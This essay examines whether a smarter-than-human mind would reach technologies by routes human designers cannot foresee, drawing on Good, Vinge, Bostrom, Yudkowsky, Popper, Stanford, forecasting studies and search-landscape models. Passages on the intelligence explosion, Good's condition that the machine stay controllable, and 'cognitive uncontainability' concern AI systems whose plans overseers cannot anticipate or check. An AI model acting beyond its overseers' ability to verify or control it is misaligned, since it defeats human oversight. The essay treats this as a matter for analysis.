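# Whether a smarter-than-human mind would find better routes to technology than human designers can imagine

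## The argument and where it comes from

Writers on future technology often describe how a machine that nobody can yet build might come to exist, including which discoveries have to come first, which tools would make the parts, and who would assemble them. A route is a sequence of such steps from present knowledge and tools to a working technology. If people can sketch one route to a technology, how much can they infer from it about the route a smarter mind would take? The question comes up mostly in discussions of the Singularity, which is what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in predictability he expected to follow.

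Yudkowsky (2008), an early theorist of the risks of artificial intelligence, made the argument briefly in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sketched a route through custom-made proteins to molecular nanotechnology (the proposed manufacture of machines and materials by placing or assembling molecules with atomic precision) and guessed that a mind running a million times faster than a human one might complete it in about a week. He added that a week at that speed amounts to more than 19,000 years of thinking, and that with that much time he would perhaps find a better way.

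The remark summarizes the argument that human designers foresee only a small part of what is technically possible, so a mind beyond ours would probably reach powerful technologies by better routes than any that people can describe. On this view, forecasts of how a Singularity will unfold should allow for such routes. A sketch like Yudkowsky's can still show that a technology is within reach, if every step in it would work. The dispute is over whether the sketch also helps predict how the technology would be reached.

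### From Good to Vinge

The idea that machines might overtake their designers is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing in 1959 how this could happen.

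Later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

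Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and he tried to explain its likely behaviour with a theory of how groups of neurons work together. But he would not speculate about the design of later machines. Ultraintelligent machines would design all of those, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge ran into the same limit while writing fiction. After "Bookworm, Run!", which the magazine *Analog* printed in March 1966, the important sequel would have been a story about the first human being with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it. He did once try something similar, and the editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. The difficulty is easy to reconstruct. An author can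 report that a character solved a problem, but to put the solution on the page the author has to have it. (Later writers call the corresponding state of mind Vingean uncertainty: being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being confident that it will reach its goal.)

Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He stated the idea in full ten years later at a NASA symposium held to encourage thinking about the technologies needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years (NASA, *Vision 21*, 1993). In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it might arrive. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks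 might "wake up" together with their users. The interface between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge uses an analogy to argue that predictability would break down. Natural selection tests adaptations in the world, over generations. People can test what-ifs in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals. Beyond that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

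Vinge did not take his slogan so literally as to rule out forecasting. In the same essay, he predicted minds that communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and selves whose pieces can be copied and merged. He also described a world without a Singularity, in which hardware becomes very powerful but its progress levels off because nobody can automate the design work needed to push it further. The argument about routes to technology is more modest than his slogan, since it applies to detailed predictions and leaves room for general ones like these.

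### The premises

Two terms need fixing first. The design space for a purpose is the set of all possible designs for it, whether or not anyone has thought of them. A smarter-than-human mind is one, artificial or enhanced, that outperforms the best human experts, and groups of them, at design and research. The argument then runs:

1. Human designers foresee only part of the design space.
2. Better routes lie in the rest.
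3. A smarter mind could find them.
4. It could test and build them at an acceptable cost.

If all four hold, such a mind would probably take a better route than any that people can describe. Many people infer from this that forecasts of a particular route deserve little confidence.

The workable routes that people can describe are a subset of all workable routes, so the most efficient route overall needs no more resources than the most efficient one people can describe. A smarter mind could also read the human proposals and fall back on them, so it need never do much worse than we would. Whether it would do better is open to dispute. If people can already describe the most efficient route, there is nothing to gain. Finding and proving a new route also takes resources, in thinking, experiments and failed attempts. The mind comes out ahead only if these, plus the resources needed to follow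 the new route, total less than the best human route requires. Premises 3 and 4 amount to the claim that the search takes few enough resources for this to hold.

To justify the word "probably", the four premises must have a joint probability above one half. Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so the joint probability is the product of four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. If the four are equal, each must be about 84 per cent for the product to exceed one half. At 80 per cent each, the product is only about 41 per cent. If one grants the first premise, the other three still need to be about 79 per cent each.

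There is some reason to grant it. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) observed that all our technological inventions have passed through "the birth canal of the human intellect". Because only one kind of mind has deliberately searched for technologies, the search has probably been patchy. It may still have found the best ones, though, and Bostrom's observation doesn't show what it missed. He added that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. That would mean more brain power should speed up nearly everything. But if the main limits are laboratory time, materials and money, a better mind would face the same delays, which would be a problem for premise 4.

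The further inference, that forecasts of the route deserve little confidence, does not follow from the premises alone, because a better route may be almost the same as the human one. A mind that cut the cost of a human design by a third would make the conclusion true and leave the forecast nearly right. For the forecast to fail badly, the better routes must differ in kind from the human ones, or be so numerous that nobody can say which one the mind would pick. Forecasts may also be unreliable even if the argument fails. If engineers have already described five routes that look equally good, a forecast that names one of them deserves little confidence, however intelligent the builder is.

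### What "route" and "better" can mean

So far "route" has meant the way to a technology. People also use the word for the way events lead into and through a Singularity. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the Singularity as "a chain of events" by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. The chain includes which of Vinge's four ways comes first, who gets there, how fast capability grows, and which technologies follow in what order. Design is only part of that chain. Laws, money and accidents also shape it, and the four premises don't cover them.

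Until a smarter mind exists, human designers choose the routes, and they can only choose ones that people have thought of. The argument therefore has little force against forecasts of what leads up to a Singularity, though these may be wrong for ordinary reasons. It has much more force against forecasts of what comes after. Good also stopped guessing at the point where a smarter mind appears. If machines take over research bit by bit, that point is less distinct, and a forecaster loses confidence gradually rather than all at once as Good did.

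Having several possible routes to a goal can also make reaching it look more likely without making any one route look likely to work. Vinge counted the variety of ways to superhuman intelligence as a reason to expect it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of his four ways has an independent 30 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, since by Vinge's own account three of the four depend in large part on improvements in computer hardware. If those three either all work or all fail, the chance drops to 51 per cent. Similarly, each new sketch of a route to a technology can make it seem more certain that the technology will be achieved and less certain which route will achieve it. The size of both effects depends on whether the sketches share a weak step.

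"Better" is also ambiguous. A better route may be faster or cheaper, or it may lead to a more capable device, and these goals can conflict. A mind in a hurry might choose a mediocre machine this year over an excellent one in ten years. If "better" means whatever the mind prefers after weighing speed, cost and capability, a forecaster has to know its purposes and circumstances as well as its abilities. Evidence that a route is better in one sense also doesn't show that it is better in the others. A design that outperforms every human design shows that more capable devices are possible, but not whether anyone could have reached them sooner or for less money.

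### Three ways of being smarter

The premises don't distinguish between ways of being smarter. Bostrom described three in his 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter on them and adds its own notes.

A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. In Bostrom's illustration, one running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would seem to slow down by the same factor. At ten thousand times human speed, waiting a day for a cell culture to grow would feel like waiting 27 years. Such a mind would find roughly what people would have found given enough time, so the claim that it could find better routes is easy to believe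 and not very radical. Testing those routes would be the hard part, because experiments would not speed up along with thought. The mind would therefore probably favour routes that need enormous amounts of calculation but few physical steps, which human engineers would reject as unbearably laborious.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks whose parts can be solved in parallel and checked separately. Bostrom imagined a planet like Earth with a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, that planet would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Such a planet could search many regions of the design space at the same time and, with enough laboratories, run many experiments in parallel, though no single experiment would finish sooner.

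Human science is already a collective of this kind, but people disagree about what its record shows. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments run out. The first graphene paper needed a flake on a substrate, some wires and low-temperature measurements. A few years later, the clearest way to a publishable result involved stacking boron nitride between graphene sheets, placing wires at exact spots and then destroying the substrate underneath. These are only forum comments, and the first commenter's count is not available to check. The disagreement still matters for premise 3, because better coordination would fix bad organisation, but if the easy problems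 are running out, a larger collective would only exhaust them sooner.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and smarter than it by at least as much as people are smarter than elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Bostrom thought its advantage would show on problems with many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately, which faster thinking or more minds might not be enough to solve. Vinge had similarly distinguished "weak" superhumanity, which is fast thinking, from the "strong" kind. He asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight, and he complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind.

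The most radical form of the argument is that such a mind might use routes people would not recognise as routes even if they saw them. This form also has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has observed a mind above the human range, so both men had to extrapolate from minds below it. The gap between humans and a superintelligence may be less drastic than the gap between dogs and humans, because humans have language and written science and dogs have neither.

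The three forms might not stay separate for long. Bostrom argued that any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others, and could do so sooner than present-day humans could. A fast mind that reached the limits of human-style thinking might spend its first subjective centuries designing a mind of better quality. The weaker version of the argument would then apply only until it succeeded. How long that took in real time would depend partly on how many slow experiments the redesign required.

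## Why human designers miss technical routes

The first premise is that human designers foresee only part of the design space. A weak form of this is easy to accept, since engineers keep building things that earlier engineers had not thought of. It is harder to say why people miss workable routes, and the remedy depends on the reason. A designer may never consider a route, may consider it and wrongly reject it, or may lack a fact needed to make sense of it.

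### Oversights, misjudgements and missing facts

The French physician René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, when he rolled up a sheet of paper, held one end to a patient's chest and put his ear to the other. Physicians had listened to chests since antiquity and had had paper for centuries, but as far as anyone knows, they hadn't thought of using it this way. More searching fixes this kind of oversight, even if the searcher isn't brilliant. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an encyclopedia entry on when one agent can foresee another's options, a program less competent than a person can still use strategies the person would not have predicted, if it searches a region that people find hard to handle.

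Experts also reject routes that would have worked. Early in the twentieth century the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 using just such a combination. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called this a "failure of nerve", meaning that the forecaster has the relevant facts but can't accept what follows from them.

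Clarke's other category, "failure of imagination", covers forecasters who reason well from known facts but don't allow for vital ones not yet discovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn what the stars are made of. He was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but he didn't know that each element absorbs and emits light at its own wavelengths, which Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out about 25 years later. Despite its name, the category doesn't cover the stethoscope, which needed no new facts.

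X-rays are a purer case, because nobody had even wished for them. Clarke, quoted in Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future*, wrote that no one had ever imagined or predicted rays that pass through solid matter as light passes through glass. He also listed inventions that people had long expected, including automobiles, submarines, telephones, spaceships, invisibility, levitation and telepathy. Nearly every item names an ability people wanted, and hardly any indicates how to achieve it. People had dreamed of flying machines for centuries without knowing that the first successful aeroplane would need a light petrol engine.

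### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about missing facts involves asking someone from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. In the version on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, the person gives sensible answers, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room. Yudkowsky then supposes that this person somehow comes up with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner.

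The blueprint shows a sealed loop of pipe, partly indoors and partly outdoors, with a fluid inside. An electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes the fluid as a gas until it is hotter than the outside air. The hot gas gives up heat through the outdoor part of the pipe and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve, where its pressure drops, and it boils at a temperature below that of the room. As it boils, it absorbs heat from the indoor air. The gas then returns to the compressor and the cycle repeats.

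A tenth-century engineer shown the blueprint for an air conditioner might have known that evaporation cools things, since people kept drinking water in porous jars for that reason. But the design also depends on the fact that a liquid's boiling point changes with pressure, which lets the same fluid boil in a cool room and condense outdoors on a hot day. Without knowing that, the engineer would see only a fluid circulating through a closed pipe and a machine that gives off heat. The engineer would also have no idea what turns the motor, and could reasonably bet that the machine wouldn't cool the room.

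Yudkowsky calls an agent with options like this "strongly cognitively uncontainable". The air conditioner is an unrecognisable solution. It would work, but a person from the tenth century who saw the design would not expect it to, because they would not know the facts that explain it. More searching would not help, because a tenth-century committee that listed every possible arrangement of pipes and pumps would still reject the air conditioner.

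The committee could discover its mistake by running the machine, since an hour in a cooled room would persuade its members even without a theory of gases. Arbital's version of the example depends on nobody running the machine or explaining it. Unrecognisable solutions are therefore a problem for people who have to judge designs on paper, including forecasters of a Singularity, who have no machine to switch on.

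Nobody knows how many of a smarter mind's designs would be like this. The LessWrong entry suggests that if we applied all of modern science to most practical problems, the best solutions would arguably be ones a tenth-century observer couldn't verify. People in both periods had the same kind of brain, and the entry raises the question of why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. It also predicts more surprises in rich domains such as human psychology, which are too large to search completely or have partly unknown rules.

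The entry cites well-understood fields as counterevidence. No mind, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence, since it would be harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel.

The thousand years in the example may also be unusual, since they include the discovery of most of the physics that governs ordinary matter. If that physics is now nearly complete, the next thousand years can't bring as many surprises of that kind. But designers can also lack facts that follow from laws they already know. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at about 35 kelvin, when the previous record for any material was 23. Physicists had known quantum mechanics and electromagnetism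 for about sixty years, but nobody had derived this result from them. Most ceramics are insulators, so a design for a ceramic power cable would have looked absurd in 1985.

### Whether anyone can predict a discovery

Karl Popper thought logic alone could show that people cannot foresee discoveries. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued against historicism, the family of theories, Marx's among them, that claim to predict the future from laws of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He concluded that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that the aim of historicism is misguided. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the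 reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the trends of his day but could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

The argument rests on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's short defence is that if knowledge grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", a line quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who discussed the subject in a lecture, *The Sources of Unpredictability in Human Affairs* (1972), and in his book *After Virtue* (1981), made the same point with a story. A Stone Age man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the hub and the axle, then realises that his prediction can't come true because he has just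 invented the wheel himself.

Predicting the full content of a discovery amounts to making the discovery. The story about the wheel is convincing because describing a wheel is most of inventing one. But people in the early twentieth century foresaw television and roughly what it would do without understanding how to make a set, an example from Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. A route also includes the construction steps, so even a forecaster who has the central idea may have decades of work still to predict.

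Mises Wire raises the more basic objection that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows it now. A professor might similarly tell students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That is true of any such questions, but the exam may not contain any. Likewise, Popper's reasoning can't show that undiscovered routes exist, let alone that they are better than the ones people have described. Mises Wire grants that history makes further surprises likely, but that conclusion rests on experience, not logic.

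Popper exempted conditional predictions, which state that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. An engineer makes this kind of prediction by working out what would happen if somebody found a material with a given property, without establishing whether such a material exists.

Popper's argument also applies to a smarter mind's own discoveries. He claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, if a mind could work out on Monday the complete design it was going to reach on Friday, it would have reached the design on Monday. A smarter mind might well predict our discoveries by making them first, but it couldn't predict its own that way. When it chose between a human route and a search for something better, it would have to estimate what the search might find, much as a research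 director does today. It might start on the human route while it searched, and then the human forecast would be right about the first steps.

### An induction from the history of science

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has the kind of evidence that Popper's argument lacks. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he described the problem of unconceived alternatives. As Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) explain in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, a scientist who chooses a theory over less promising rivals also fails to conceive of valid alternatives that scientists will accept later. Since this has happened repeatedly, Stanford infers that it is probably happening now. In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) describes the argument as a version of underdetermination, the thesis that the same data can support more than one theory, joined to a historical argument. The historical part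 has the same form as the older "pessimistic induction", which says that since scientists have had to give up many past theories, they will probably have to give up present ones too.

*Review of the book Exceeding Our Grasp* points out that Stanford took his cases from biology, while earlier writers on the subject had mostly used physics. One case is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which cells all over the body throw off tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. Darwin seems not to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, even though he was intelligent enough to think of it and had much of the evidence.

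One reply is that scientists now search much more thoroughly than in Darwin's day. There are far more of them, with better instruments, so they should be less likely to miss a serious alternative. Stanford disagreed in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), arguing that professionalisation, peer review and Big Science increasingly hinder unorthodox theories. Both sides could be right, since a large profession might search very thoroughly near its accepted ideas and hardly look elsewhere. Engineers may be less exposed to this problem than theorists because they can win over sceptics by showing that an unorthodox machine works, though somebody still has to pay for the first one.

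*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* raises a different objection, that history gives no evidence that unconceived alternatives exist in any particular field. An average over all of science could hide large differences between fields. Few surprises may be left in the chemistry of common reactions and many in the study of the brain, so a forecaster needs to know which field a route depends on. Mizrahi (2019), in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction Over the History of Science*, defends his charge that Stanford's reasoning proves too much. Philosophers have often failed to think of good objections to their own views, so a parallel induction would count against Stanford's conclusion. This is a fair warning to anyone persuaded by the argument about routes, but it gives no reason to think that scientists have stopped overlooking alternatives.

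Replacing a false theory doesn't always change the technology based on it. Physicists replaced Newton's mechanics with Einstein's, but engineers still plan most space flights with Newton's. Later human scientists also came up with all of Stanford's alternatives. His history is good evidence that people at any given time miss a great deal, which is enough for the first premise, but it can't show that they miss things no human would ever think of.

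### How technology forecasts have scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

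The best-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. Muehlhauser warns that the overall figure is hard to interpret, since nobody polled other experts in 1967 for comparison and many of the forecasts were vague. The judges disagreed about one of the vague ones, "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

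Kahn and Wiener do seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list, which could mean only that they thought most of the items had a good chance. Muehlhauser found a clue to what they meant in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They gave these even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which he translates into probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Each of the original hundred would have needed a probability above 83 per cent to be more likely than everything in that range.

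Accuracy also varied widely by field. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field. Albright attributes this to steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in computing and communication in 1967. A forecaster could extend such a trend without knowing how engineers would keep it going.

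Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013) and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasters who got the date wrong were as likely to be too early as too late. They also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic systems did better than the rest, but their data did not explain why. Their co-author Carie Mullins had prepared a related review for the US Defense Department in 2012. In that review, methods that extend measured trends predicted timing better than methods based on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The review also warned against forecasts with no dates, measures or testable events.

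These studies are mainly about outcomes, but the argument is about routes. Kahn and Wiener sometimes named a route too. Their best-rated forecast was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Light pipes are now called optical fibres, and three years after the forecast the glassmaker Corning produced the first fibre clear enough for long-distance telephone lines. The guess about the route was good, but the forecast would have been accurate without it. If Kahn and Wiener had named a route for all hundred innovations, they could have got both outcome and route right for at most 45 per cent, the share with a correct outcome, and the figure would probably have been much lower. Nobody seems to have scored named routes on this scale, though failed forecasts of the route to AI are easy to find.

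These scores also don't directly test the first premise, because Albright started from a list of forecasts and counted how many came true. Measuring what people fail to foresee would require a list of inventions that arrived, and a check of how many of them anyone had described beforehand, and by what route. Clarke's examples are a start on such a list, but he picked them because they were surprising, so they can't show how common surprises are.

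### Routes that people foresaw correctly

Some people have described a route decades before anyone could follow it. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket. His central result was an equation for the speed that a rocket gains by burning its fuel:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the exhaust speed, and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's masses before and after the burn. Reaching orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. An ordinary black-powder rocket, with an exhaust speed of perhaps 0.8 kilometres per second, would need an m₀ more than 100,000 times its m₁. A rocket burning liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, with an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, would need an m₀ only about 8.5 times its m₁. Tsiolkovsky proposed that pair of propellants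 and later described rockets that drop their empty stages. The upper stages of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon, burned hydrogen and oxygen.

Known physics was also enough to rule out some routes. In Jules Verne's 1865 novel, a 900-foot cannon fires the travellers toward the Moon. Reaching escape speed within the barrel would require an acceleration more than 20,000 times that of gravity, which would kill them at once.

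Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard saw that if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. One splitting nucleus leads to two, then four, and after eighty doublings to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

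Szilard didn't know which element would work, and he failed to find one in several years of searching. In December 1938 he suggested that the Admiralty withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nuclei were splitting. Early in 1939 Szilard and others confirmed that the splitting nuclei released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He had made a conditional prediction of the sort Popper allowed, and he was right about the general mechanism, but the fact that made it practical was discovered by people who weren't looking for it.

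Rutherford's mistake is harder to place in Clarke's scheme. It was a failure of imagination because he couldn't have known about fission, and he was right that the methods of his day used far more energy than they released. But physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932, and Szilard needed no other new fact to see that a chain reaction was conceivable, so Rutherford's mistake was also partly a failure of nerve.

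Tsiolkovsky and Szilard each relied on a physical relationship that holds regardless of the engineering details. Whether each route could work depended largely on one measurable quantity, the exhaust speed for Tsiolkovsky's rockets and the number of neutrons released for Szilard's chain reaction. Neither had to foresee the pumps, alloys, guidance systems or purification plants that later took up most of the effort. Richard Feynman took the same approach in 1959 when he estimated how small people could make machines, and the engineer Eric Drexler later developed it into a method called exploratory engineering. We remember these predictions because they came true, so they are weak evidence of how often the approach succeeds.

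A technical route can also go unused even when the calculations behind it are sound. Kahn and Wiener forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation, and the physics was sound. In a 1962 test called Sedan, American engineers had moved about twelve million tons of earth in Nevada with a single underground nuclear explosion. But the explosion also spread radioactive fallout across several states, and people kept digging with machines and ordinary explosives.

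## Whether better routes are there to be found

The second premise is that the part of the design space people overlook contains better routes. The size of design spaces makes this seem plausible. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. Life on Earth can have tried only a tiny fraction of them. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) cites an estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. If each of 10⁴⁰ organisms had tested a thousand new sequences, they would have covered about one sequence in 10⁸⁷.

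But a large space can be full of useless designs. A combination lock with 10¹³⁰ settings still opens at only one. A large space can also be easy to search. Suppose a machine has 100 switches, and each one improves its performance when turned on, however the others are set. The machine has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰, yet anyone who tries each switch once will find the best setting while leaving nearly all the others untried.

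Proteins offer some evidence beyond the arithmetic. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random units, and looked for ones that stick to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They found four unrelated kinds, and estimated that roughly one random sequence in 10¹¹ could stick to ATP. If the share is similar for chains of 100 units, about 10¹¹⁹ sequences of that length could do so, nearly all of them untried. But sticking to a molecule is an easy task, and the experiment doesn't show that any untried sequence does it better than the proteins cells already have.

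### Peaks and valleys

Biologists picture a design space as a landscape. Each point is a design, similar designs are neighbours, and a point's height shows how well the design works. Adami's *Tripping the Walks Fantastic* credits Sewall Wright with introducing this idea in 1932. Local search looks for a better design by making small changes to an existing one. The searcher climbs until every neighbouring design is lower. That point is a local peak, and there may be much higher peaks elsewhere.

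In the 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his co-workers developed the NK model to study how often this happens. A design has N parts, and each part's contribution to the design's score depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. The model draws the contributions at random between 0 and 1, and the score is their average. If K is zero, the parts act independently, like the 100 switches, and there is only one peak. If K is N − 1, changing any part redraws every contribution, so the scores of neighbouring designs are unrelated.

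In that extreme case, a design with N neighbours has one chance in N + 1 of scoring higher than all of them, which would make it a local peak. With 100 yes-or-no parts, about 10²⁸ designs are local peaks. A local search typically stops at a score of about 0.57, while the best design overall scores about 0.8.

Daniel Levinthal applied the model to companies in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his simulations, a company's form at its founding had a lasting effect because it influenced which peak the company reached. Such results depend on the modeller's choices. *Pseudo-NK*, a later paper on the same model, argues that the tool was poorly adapted from biology and that this has held back its use in economics and management. The model shows how a searcher can get stuck, but it doesn't measure how rugged the landscape is for any real technology.

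A small example makes the problem easier to see. It has three parts, each either absent (0) or present (1):

| Design | Parts added to 000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 0.50 |
| 100 | one | 0.40 |
| 010 | one | 0.30 |
| 001 | one | 0.40 |
| 110 | two | 0.20 |
| 101 | two | 0.45 |
| 011 | two | 0.30 |
| 111 | three | 0.90 |

Adding any one part to the design at 000 makes it worse, so local search stays there. Adding two parts at once doesn't help either, since the best pair scores only 0.45. The searcher has to add all three to reach 0.90. A searcher who started at 110, 101 or 011 would reach 111 by making the best single change.

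When electric motors became available in the late nineteenth century, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building, which gained them little. The large gains came about forty years later, when owners found a better design. They gave each machine its own motor, arranged the machines in the order of the work and moved into single-storey buildings.

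The number of possible changes to a design grows quickly with the number of parts changed at once. A design with 100 yes-or-no parts has 100 possible single changes, 4,950 double changes and 161,700 triple changes. Testing all the triple changes would take about 443 years at one test a day, or 112 days at one a minute. A searcher who understands why certain parts might work together can skip nearly all of these tests. That understanding matters more than speed once the good combinations involve ten parts instead of three.

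Kaznatcheev argues in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* that on some fitness landscapes natural selection can't reach even a local peak in a feasible time. If so, a design that has been improving for millions of years may still have room to improve through small changes, given more time.

### Why structure matters

In a completely random landscape, a great many designs are better than the one where a local search stops. But testing one design reveals nothing about any other, so even a brilliant searcher can only keep sampling.

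In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of this, the no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that any two search methods that never repeat a test perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a fixed set of designs. If there are three designs, for example, and each either works or fails, there are eight possible assignments. Whichever design a method tests first works in four of them. If it fails, four assignments remain, and each untested design works in two of those, so the failure doesn't help the searcher choose which to test next.

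The no-free-lunch theorem gives equal weight to every possible assignment of scores to designs, and nearly all of these are noise. Real problems have structure: a slightly thicker beam is usually slightly stiffer, and the equations that describe a bridge also describe an aircraft wing, so experience with one design helps with others. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a smarter mind can search no better than a stupid one. If it did, it would also show that engineers do no better than people who bolt parts together at random. The theorem is also only about how to find good designs, and has no bearing on whether they exist.

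Some problems have almost no structure to guide a search, because people deliberately removed it. A well-made cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a nearly correct guess looks no different from a completely wrong one. A smarter mind couldn't reach the key by gradually improving its guesses, so it would have to find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key.

### What evolution missed

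Natural selection is a local search whose results anyone can inspect. In fish, a nerve runs almost straight from the brain to the gills. In mammals, the corresponding nerve serves the voice box but still loops around a large artery near the heart, so it lengthened as giraffes' necks did. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the giraffe's nerve at fifteen feet. Rerouting it would take several genetic changes at once, each useless without the others, and such combinations seldom arise by chance. If each of five gene variants is present in a tenth of a population, all five occur together in only one animal in 100,000.

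Even a single useful mutation will probably die out, and one that survives spreads slowly. By a standard formula in population genetics, a new mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of taking over a population. If it does, it takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000.

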